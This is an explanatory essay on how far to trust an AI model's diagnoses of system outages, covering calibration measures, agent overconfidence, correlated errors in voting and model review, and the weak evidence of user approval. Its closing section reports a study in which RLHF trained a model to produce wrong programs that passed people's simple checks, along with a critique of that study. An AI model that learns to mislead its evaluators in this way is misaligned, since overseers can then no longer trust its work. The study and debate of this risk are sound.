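Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right at each confidence level. A perfectly calibrated assistant is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% confident.

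To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over individual answers, where *f* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower value is better for both measures.

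Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses, and 60 are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. Each right diagnosis adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81)/100 = 0.33. If the assistant had stated 60% every time, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score 0.24.

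An assistant that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right diagnosis has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right diagnosis has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

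Now suppose the assistant states 95% confidence for 50 of the diagnoses and gets 40 right, and states 85% for the other 50 and gets 20 right. It is still overconfident by 30 percentage points on average, but the diagnoses it is more confident in are right more often.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
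| 95% for one group, 85% for the other | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% for the same two groups | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The last two rows contain the same information about which diagnoses to trust. Someone who knew the assistant's record could get usable probabilities by reading "95%" as 80% and "85%" as 40%.

A likelihood ratio expresses the same thing. The assistant says "95%" for 40 of the 60 right diagnoses and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so "95%" has a likelihood ratio of (40/60)/(10/40), or about 2.7. "85%" has a ratio of about 0.44, so it is evidence against the diagnosis. If the assistant always says "90%", the ratio is 1 and the engineer learns nothing from it.

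### Agents that expect to succeed

AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, tend to be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. A second agent running the same model then estimated the probability that each finished change was correct. It could read the code but not run it.

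| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The AUROC values are the more discouraging result. The reviewers were almost as confident about the failures as about the successes, so a reader could not correct for their optimism by subtracting a constant amount.

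All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before any code existed, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues plausibly suggest that a finished change that looks sensible distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. A diagnosis with a neat mechanism could easily do the same.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before stating its confidence reduced overconfidence. One change that later failed looked like a sensible one-line addition to the ordinary reviewer, which gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%. Across the experiment, the share of failed changes that received a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell about equally for right and wrong changes, so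 looking for bugs did not make that model better at telling them apart.

These agents were predicting whether a repair would work, and a repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right. Newer models may also do better. But an assistant investigating an outage is in a similar position, because it also has to judge a long piece of work without seeing the result.

In a long investigation, good calibration on each step does not determine how confident to be in the conclusion. Suppose a diagnosis depends on ten steps and the assistant is right 95% of the time on each. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right only 60% of the time, but if the errors all fall in the same few investigations, the figure could be as high as 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and also follows agents for up to 50 steps. The agents'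 stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over the whole run hid overconfidence that appeared late.

### What raises confidence without raising accuracy

Searching the logs may not help an assistant judge how sure it should be. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that whether tool use helps with this depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, without tools, with tools it could use when prompted, and after training to use them. In each condition, they measured its average confidence on the questions it got wrong, where any confidence was misplaced, and compared the results.

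Web search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, that confidence went from 0.88 without search to 0.90 with prompting and 0.95 after training. When the model could run code to solve maths problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell, for example from 0.97 to 0.91 and then 0.89 on MATH-500. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback. Search returns noisy text in which a model can nearly always find something that seems to support its answer, while a program that crashes or prints an absurd number gives it a reason to doubt the answer.

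The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only on factual questions and code only on maths. Even with code, it was about 89% confident in its wrong answers. But the explanation fits incident work well. Searching thousands of log lines for signs of a connection shortage will probably turn up some, whether or not a shortage caused the failure.

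Confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the same answer, word for word, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 points when the researchers read token probabilities, 18 when they asked for a percentage and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". The effect varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under 2 for the larger Llama.

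This suggests an easy precaution, which is to paste the diagnosis into a new session as a colleague's suggestion and ask there how likely it is to be right. Doing so improved calibration in the experiment, but three in four of the answers the models judged were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would have helped. The precaution also may not work for every model. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex favoured its own code by 23 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was more confident in GPT's code than in its own.

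### Correcting the figure

If the outcomes of an assistant's past answers are known, anyone can correct its confidence figures without changing the model. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns each stated figure into a probability. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews and reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the curve preserves the order of the figures. Like the assistant that says "60%" every time, the corrected reviewer gives calibrated probabilities that barely distinguish one case from another.

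Training the model can improve the ranking too. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions and had it state a confidence *p* with each answer. It earned a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer was right and −*p*² if it was wrong. To see why this encourages honesty, suppose the answer has a probability *q* of being right. The expected reward is

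*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*qp* − *p*²

which is largest when *p* = *q*. At that point the reward equals *q*², so the model also gains from being right more often.

The training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A model that was right 35.8% of the time and stated that figure for every question would have a Brier score of 0.23. The trained model did better than this, so it must have stated higher confidence, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to flag doubtful steps as it reasoned, and the share of wrong answers that came with a flag rose from 38% to 59%. For a diagnosis, a flag on a particular step could be more useful than an overall percentage, because it shows the engineer what to check.

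Other researchers adjust the model's internal components. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reduced ECE on factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in one small model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in another. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports improvements on five multiple-choice tests. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a company renting an assistant doesn't have.

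It is uncertain whether any of these gains would hold for a new kind of failure. Xuan and colleagues trained agents to state calibrated confidence while searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then tested them on questions from outside the training data. Calibration error fell there too, and the gains carried over to live web search. The results are encouraging, but the new questions were still short factual ones with a single correct answer. Guo and colleagues found that the gain varied even among sets of factual questions. An outage with an unfamiliar cause would differ much more from the training data, and neither experiment included one.

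### Calibration on root-cause analysis

*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, was an early attempt to measure calibration on root-cause analysis itself. It started from language models that read a description of a cloud incident and wrote a probable cause. GPT-4 was the best of them and was right 43% of the time, while the others were right between 22% and 31% of the time.

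Their method used GPT-4 again, this time to judge the diagnoses. For each incident, the method retrieved an average of about 15 similar past incidents, with their recorded causes, from a store of 98,308. GPT-4 first judged whether this history was enough to reason about the new incident, then rated the proposed cause against it. The researchers used another 2,000 incidents to find the best way to turn the two scores into a confidence figure, and tested the result on 3,000 more.

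The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.053 and 0.084, depending on which model had written the diagnosis. Using GPT-4's rating of the cause alone, without fitting, gave an error of 0.261 to 0.459. With fitting but without the question about whether there was enough history, the error was 0.156 to 0.219. That question mattered a good deal because GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes when there was little history.

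GPT-4 labelled most of these cases by deciding whether each proposed cause matched the recorded one, with a cut-off chosen to agree with human labels on a separate sample. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore partly measures whether GPT-4 agrees with itself. Human reviewers checked GPT-4's own diagnoses in the top band, where confidence was 80% to 100%, and judged 86% of them clearly similar or very similar to the recorded cause. This is good support for the confidence scores in that band, but the reviewers didn't check the lower bands, and the recorded causes could themselves be wrong.

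A search found no more recent measurement of calibration on root-cause analysis. Related work on software includes *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) and *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), which deals with confidence in parts of generated code. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tested a newer diagnostic assistant on ten faults planted in a cloud system, and the assistant named the right cause every time. An assistant that is right only 75% of the time would get ten out of ten in about one such test in 18, so this record could not justify a stated confidence of 95%.

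### A log of past diagnoses

A log of the assistant's earlier diagnoses on the same system would make its stated confidence of 90% usable. For each diagnosis, the log would record the confidence the assistant stated and the cause that people later confirmed. The engineer could then look up how often the assistant had been right when it said 90%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, automated this idea. For each new task, their program finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows the model some of this history, asks for a revised figure, and averages that figure with the past success rate. Across nine collections of tasks and four models, the method had much lower calibration error than asking the same question ten times, and it ranked answers at least as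 well in 23 of 24 comparisons. On agent tasks, setting aside the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

Most companies have far fewer confirmed incidents than the roughly 500 to 12,000 graded tasks in each of these researchers' collections. If 60 of 100 diagnoses in a confidence band were right, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%, using a 95% interval. If 6 of 10 were right, the interval runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use. With ten cases per band, even an assistant that is perfectly calibrated at 60% will show an average gap of 12 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy by chance alone. A small company would do better with two or three wide bands than with ten narrow ones.

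The log also has to record which claim each confidence figure referred to. "The release caused it" might warrant 95% confidence if it means that the failure wouldn't have happened without the release, but only 30% if it means that the release alone was enough to cause it. Marking both simply as "right" would combine the results for two different claims. Engineers also shouldn't record a diagnosis as confirmed just because it sounded convincing and nobody objected. If they test the doubtful diagnoses but accept the confident ones untested, the log will make the assistant look very well calibrated at 90% even if it isn't.

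The check has to be repeated when the model changes. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the gap between predicted and actual success was 38 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 55 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a correction that suited one would have been off by 17 points for the other. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a log from another model often worked nearly as well as the model's own, but failed where the two models made mistakes on different cases. The check also has to be repeated when the assistant's tools change, as the search experiment shows, and when the company's own systems change, because that changes which failures occur.

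In the checkout example, the engineer had put the probability of "release alone" at 30% before she asked about confidence. If, according to its log, the assistant says "90%" about nearly everything, she should stay at 30%. If the assistant had said "95%", and its log for this kind of claim matched the earlier example with the two groups, the likelihood ratio of 2.7 would raise the probability to about 53%. Even that is probably too high, because the assistant's confidence presumably rests on the same timing and pool sizes she has already counted.

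## Agreement between models and between runs

The engineer could also ask the same model several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call majority voting or self-consistency. She could ask models from different companies, or ask another model to review the assistant's diagnosis.

When five answers all name the release as the cause, the agreement is weaker evidence the more likely the models are to make the same mistake.

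### When votes add up

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters answering a yes-or-no question are each right more than half the time, and their errors are independent (one voter's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely), the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and 98% of the time with 101.

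Two models can both be wrong and still disagree, because a diagnosis has more than two possible answers. Suppose each model diagnoses failures correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and both are wrong in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If two wrong answers match one time in ten, the models agree on a wrong answer in 1.6% of cases. When the models agree, they are therefore right 0.36/(0.36 + 0.016) ≈ 96% of the time.

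Now suppose the two models tend to fail on the same cases. Each is still right 60% of the time, but both are right in 52% of cases and both are wrong in 32%. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 80% of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer in 25.6% of cases. An agreed answer is therefore right 0.52/(0.52 + 0.256), or 67%, of the time, barely better than the 60% for one model alone.

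| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree on the right answer | 36% | 52% |
| Models agree on a wrong answer | 1.6% | 25.6% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 96% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 15 | 1.35 |
| Chance that the first model is right if they disagree | 38% | 36% |

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model agrees with the first 60% of the time when the first is right and 4% of the time when the first is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 15. If their errors are correlated, the figures are 87% and 64%.

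You can't tell from a single agreement which column applies, but a series of incidents can give you a clue. Two models that are each right 60% of the time would agree on 38% of incidents if their errors were independent, and on 78% in the correlated example. If two mediocre assistants nearly always agree, they are probably making the same mistakes.

For larger groups, a formula that *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits to Kish gives the effective number of independent votes:

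effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of votes and *ρ* is the average correlation between one vote being right and another being right. Five models with *ρ* = 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent votes. Adding models hardly helps, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.7 here.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct votes. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* (*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, 2026), so the share varies as much as it would with fewer independent voters. The formula doesn't directly give the probability that the majority is right.

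Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, do calculate that probability for yes-or-no questions. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score, and that the scores have a correlation *ρ*, which they call the latent correlation. If each voter is right with probability *p*, the accuracy of an unlimited number of voters approaches

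Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.6 and a latent correlation of 0.6, the limit is 63%. However many such voters the engineer adds, she gains only three points over a single one.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm, they did so in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, they did so in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for random choice.

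Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. So when two assistants from different companies agree on a cause, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one assistant's answer.

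*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure, CAPA, that corrects for this. It works like Cohen's kappa, but calculates the agreement expected by chance from the two models' accuracy. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups.

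These two studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted the questions that every model got wrong. Voting can't correct these errors, because no model gave the right answer. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%). The 18 models Chen tried on hard programming problems all got the same 5 of 63 wrong (7.9%).

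When graduate-level science questions came with a list of options, there was no question that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options and the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). These counts are small, but an engineer asking why checkout failed is also asking an open-ended question, because the assistant has no list of options that is sure to include the right cause.

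Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models understate the risk that a whole group fails together. On the maths problems, all 67 models were wrong at once about 2.5 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. The effective number of votes uses only pairwise correlation, so it may make a large panel look safer than it is.

Asking the same model again adds even less evidence than asking a different model. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks, including checking programs for bugs. Two runs of the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, compared with about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. Taking the majority verdict of three runs barely reduced the loss from errors.

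Chen measured the correlation between errors and got 0.80 for runs of one model and 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, five votes would count as about 1.2 independent votes if they came from one model and 1.9 if they came from different models. Three different models beat three runs of the best one by an average of 2.7 points. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that changing the instructions for each run to get the same variety didn't work for competition mathematics.

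Mixing models can reduce accuracy if some are much worse than others. Chen tested every possible group of three from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had a similar result with 15 models. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company with one clearly better assistant is therefore better off relying on it than letting two weaker ones outvote it.

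### Why diagnoses share mistakes

Models have extra reasons to make the same mistake when they diagnose failures. Models that learned from the same public incident reports may all tend to blame the latest release. If a search tool returns only the first 200 log lines and the database slowdown appears in line 300, every model that uses the tool will miss it. If an alert reads "checkout failing", they may all start at checkout and never look at the backup.

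*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that two diagnostic systems, FoA and mABC, blamed on the same wrong service. In a demonstration shop, the inventory service stopped accepting connections, which made the cart service fail. Both systems blamed the cart. FoA followed a fixed procedure that didn't include reading the logs. mABC started from the alert and followed the calls each service received, but inventory was no longer receiving any.

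The cart's log contained hundreds of lines about refused connections to inventory. Three simpler assistants could read that log, and all three named inventory. All five systems ran on the same language model, GPT-6 Luna, so their answers differed because of what they read. An engineer who consulted only FoA and mABC would have seen two quite different systems agree on the wrong service.

### Voting and debate on root-cause tasks

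Bi and colleagues also ran some assistants three times on each of 90 failures with known causes. With GPT-6 Luna, the two assistants that could investigate in several steps were right in some runs and wrong in others on 32% to 36% of the failures, and wrong every time on another 14% to 16%. Given their average accuracy of about 69%, at least two of the three runs must have been right in roughly 67% to 74% of cases. Taking the most common answer would therefore probably have raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

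GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, gave mixed results across its three runs on only 7% to 8% of the failures. But well over half of its wrong answers came on failures that all three runs got wrong, compared with about half for Luna. Repeated runs would therefore have revealed a smaller share of Sol's mistakes than of Luna's, unless the wrong runs named different causes.

*mABC* (2024) introduces a diagnosis system of the same name in which agents can call a vote on another agent's answer. If they reject it, that agent has to answer again. With GPT-4 Turbo, removing the vote lowered the score for finding root causes from 54.4 to 44.8 on one dataset and from 45.5 to 40.1 on another. Some of that benefit may come from the extra attempt rather than from agreement. The agents also see the answer before they vote, and an agent's vote gains weight whenever it matches the final outcome, even if that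 outcome was wrong.

In the comparison by Bi and colleagues, mABC produced an answer in 132 of 180 attempts and was right in 28. The comparison didn't test the effect of voting separately, so voting may still have helped, but it clearly didn't make up for what the agents failed to look at. *Hypothesize-Then-Verify* (2026) likewise argues that voting agents still tend to converge on similar lines of reasoning.

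*Loom* (Begleiter, Egert Berg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of consensus. Loom is a diagnostic system from NVIDIA that runs many small coded checks on the records. Each check that finds something produces a hypothesis, such as high processor use on a particular server. Loom turns each hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates a weighted average of the vectors. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses closest to the average, recalculates, and repeats until the weights settle. A language model writes the diagnosis from the highest-ranked hypotheses.

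Begleiter and colleagues tested Loom with and without this reweighting on 136 incidents from a public collection. Loom was fully right in 39.0% of cases with reweighting (53 incidents) and 33.1% without it (45 incidents). Loom also reduces the weight of checks with similar descriptions, to prevent duplicates from dominating. With that step off, reweighting made a bigger difference, 44.9% against 35.3%. The researchers think Loom did best without the step because it had grouped checks that pointed to different kinds of fault.

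Consensus helped Loom, at least on this one collection. But the votes come from coded checks on the same records, so Loom is a poor guide to what happens when several models investigate separately. The number of hypotheses can also be misleading. In one incident, 192 of 206 hypotheses were hardly separate findings, because they all came from a single unreliable check that generates many possible reasons for any server under strain. Loom still ranked the right cause first.

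Some systems have models debate before they settle on an answer. *SWE-Debate* (2025) used debate to locate faults in software and plan repairs, and resolved 41.4% of its tasks, compared with 37.2% without the debate. Having several alternatives to consider seems to have helped more than debating them, since the figure fell to 31.4% without the step that generated multiple candidate chains through the code.

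Debate can also make a good answer worse. *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (2025) analysed 786 unsuccessful debates on coding tasks and found some in which the agents started with a right answer and abandoned it. When agents gave in to a wrong answer, the most common reason was a false assumption they had come to share (49% of those cases), and another was peer pressure. *POIROT* (2026), in which agents vote on which component failed, requires them to consult one another first. This may spread useful facts, but it also means that their votes are no longer independent.

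### When one model reviews another

A reviewer without an answer key can only compare a diagnosis with its own answer or with evidence it gathers. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging by its own answers overrated less accurate models, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as right. It also underrated more accurate models, because it gave them no credit for right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

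Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). Using a reviewer from a different company probably helps, but similarity also affected scores across model families.

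Unanimous approval from several reviewers can be weaker evidence than a split vote. Li and Hai show that this can happen when reviewers' votes are more closely correlated on bad cases than on good ones. As an extreme example, suppose five reviewers each approve a right diagnosis 80% of the time, independently, so that all five approve 33% of right diagnoses. Suppose also that 40% of wrong diagnoses are plausible enough that all five reviewers approve them, and that all five reject the rest. Unanimous approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.33/0.40, or about 0.8, and counts slightly against the diagnosis. A four-to-one vote for approval would be excellent evidence that the diagnosis is right, because only right diagnoses get split votes in this example.

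The number of approvals to require also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Choosing the number this way reduced Li and Hai's measure of loss by about 13% compared with always using a majority. Accounting for correlation as well brought the total reduction to about 16%. For the shop, one vote that the release caused the failure might be enough to justify a rollback, but closing the case should require much more.

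### Getting more from a second opinion

Disagreement between models is easy to check for and is a useful warning. In both columns of the table, it lowers the probability that the first model is right from 60% to less than 40%. But the second model disagrees with 96% of the first model's wrong answers when their errors are independent, and with only 36% when their errors are correlated. An engineer should therefore take disagreement seriously, but not assume that the models would have disagreed if the diagnosis were wrong.

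She can also use disagreement to decide what to check. If one model's answer is "release alone" and another's is "release and backup together", the two answers differ on whether the smaller pool would have failed with the database at its normal speed. That depends on how long requests held their connections before 14:02.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the investigators start from different records and can't see each other's answers. The engineer could give one model the release history and checkout's logs, and another the database metrics and the schedule of jobs. She should leave out the colleague's "must be the release" and ask each model what caused the failures, not whether the release did. But a model with too little to read makes more mistakes, so each one needs enough evidence to find the cause alone. Riddell and colleagues found that withholding metrics made models worse at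 locating faults, and FoA failed on the inventory case because it never read the logs.

She also has to check that the models' diagnoses make the same claim, since two diagnoses can both attribute the failure to the release when only one includes the backup.

Suppose a second model works from separate records, is right 60% of the time like the models in the table, and picks at random among the wrong explanations when it is wrong. Checkout has only two wrong explanations, so the model will name "release alone" 60% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it isn't. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3, far below the 15 in the table, because wrong answers match more often when there are so few alternatives. Agreement would raise the probability of "release alone" from 30% to 56%. If the second model had read the assistant's summary first and shared its errors to the extent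 shown in the correlated column, the probability would rise only to 37%. Both figures are well below the 90% the engineer needs to close the case.

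## User satisfaction and expert approval

The engineer rolls back the release at 14:25, and checkout stops failing within a few minutes. She gives the assistant's answer a thumbs-up, a colleague marks the ticket resolved, and the team records the release as the cause. A company that counts such successes may conclude that it can trust the assistant's diagnoses.

### What people know when they approve

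People can approve of a diagnosis in several ways, and what they know at the time varies a lot.

| Form of approval | What the person usually knew | What else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The text of the answer | Clear or flattering writing, or a match with the user's own guess |
| High usefulness rating | How the investigation felt, and perhaps how it ended | An answer that named the wrong cause but pointed to a good place to look |
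| Engineer accepts the diagnosis | The answer and any records she opened | Time pressure, or the lack of a better idea |
| Ticket marked resolved | The symptom stopped | A fix that works for several causes, or a failure that ended by itself |
| Shorter outage | When the failure began and ended | An easier fault, a faster alert or a simpler way to roll back |

The team at the shop knew that the errors stopped after the rollback. This would be expected under both "release alone" and "both together", so the recovery can't distinguish them. It is evidence against "backup alone", unless the backup happened to finish at about the same time. Even if the recovery ruled out "backup alone", the probability of "release alone" would rise only from 30% to 46%. The probability that the release was necessary for the failure, which is what justifies the rollback, would rise from 65% to 100%. The recovery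 is therefore much stronger evidence for the rollback as a fix than for "release alone" as the explanation.

The thumbs-up and the closed ticket add nothing if the team gave them because the errors stopped.

### What an approval is worth

If users approve 80% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14. For a diagnosis with a 60% probability of being right, an approval raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.71 and the probability to 63%. A disapproval has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, and lowers the probability from 60% to 50%, so in this example it is considerably more informative than an approval.

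The approval rate is also a poor guide to accuracy. Users would approve 76% of the assistant's diagnoses if it were right 60% of the time, and still approve 70% if it were never right.

The value of an approval as evidence depends most on how often users approve wrong diagnoses. If they approved only 20% of them, an approval would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the probability that a diagnosis is right from 60% to 86%. A company can't calculate this rate from its ratings alone, because it needs some other way to find out which diagnoses were wrong.

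Collecting more ratings of the same diagnosis can't make up for weak ratings, because people who read the same persuasive paragraph are likely to make the same mistake, much as similar models do. Ten approvals with a likelihood ratio of 1.14 each would raise the probability that the diagnosis is correct from 60% to 85% only if they were independent.

### Raters who already knew the cause

Approval is better evidence when the rater already knows what caused the failure. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of this kind from Microsoft. Language models used the title and summary written when an incident began to suggest a root cause. The researchers then contacted the people who had resolved 50 recent incidents and interviewed the 25 who replied.

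The engineer picked the best of five suggestions, or none, from each of four OpenAI models and rated each choice from 1 to 5 for correctness and for readability. Two older, much smaller models offered one suggestion each. Every model scored higher for readability than for correctness.

Readability scores did not distinguish the weakest model, RoBERTa, from one of the strongest, Davinci. Both scored 3.56 for readability, but RoBERTa scored 1.56 for correctness and Davinci 2.88. RoBERTa had produced only 160 different root causes for 2,621 incidents, so it was mostly repeating stock phrases.

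The correctness scores are generous. Ahmed and colleagues got an average of 3.52 by taking the highest score that any OpenAI model received for each incident. An engineer couldn't have picked out the best suggestion during an outage, because she wouldn't yet have known the cause. The researchers also defined correctness as being helpful and relevant compared with the actual cause, so a suggestion could be rated correct without naming that cause.

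More than 70% of the engineers gave the models three or more out of five for overall usefulness. One said a suggestion could guide the investigation without being correct, but another worried that a wrong one would make it longer. The sample was small and the models are long out of date, but the gap between readability and correctness is a good reason to ask about them separately.

### Convincing wrong answers

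Most people who approve a diagnosis don't know the cause beforehand. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures how often such people are misled. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judges correct. In the example with approval rates of 80% and 70%, false trust is 37%.

The AI in that experiment was right half the time. Users accepted more of its answers when they also saw an account of its reasoning, whether the model had written it before or after the answer. The rate of false trust was very high when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. An engineer could therefore ask the assistant for the best evidence against "release alone" before deciding whether to accept it.

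Experience with an unreliable assistant may not stop people from being persuaded by it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to an assistant that argued for wrong answers. They noticed that it was unreliable, rating how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for a helpful assistant. On the final trial, it still persuaded them 61% of the time, significantly more than the chance baseline. Their accuracy on that trial fell slightly, from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, so the conversations hadn't helped.

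### Training on approval

Companies also commonly use human approval to train assistants, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people often approve wrong answers that sound right, this training could make the assistant's mistakes more convincing.

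*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on programming problems and questions about long stories. In a pilot, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a small model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

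After training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the model was hardly any better at the task. On problems that the model got wrong both times, they approved 29.6% of its wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. If they had approved 80% of right programs each time, a right program would have been 2.7 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one before training, and 1.7 times as likely after.

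Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers didn't see the story at all. Under those conditions, the assistant could learn to sound right but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

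Chandna and colleagues re-ran one version of the story experiment with the full text and a newer model, and found that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

I think the numbers are poor evidence that ordinary training makes assistants misleading, and are useful only for showing how often the students accepted wrong programs, since the cut-off text doesn't change what the students did. Even with the complete interface, ten minutes and a way to run the code, they accepted almost three in ten of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training began.

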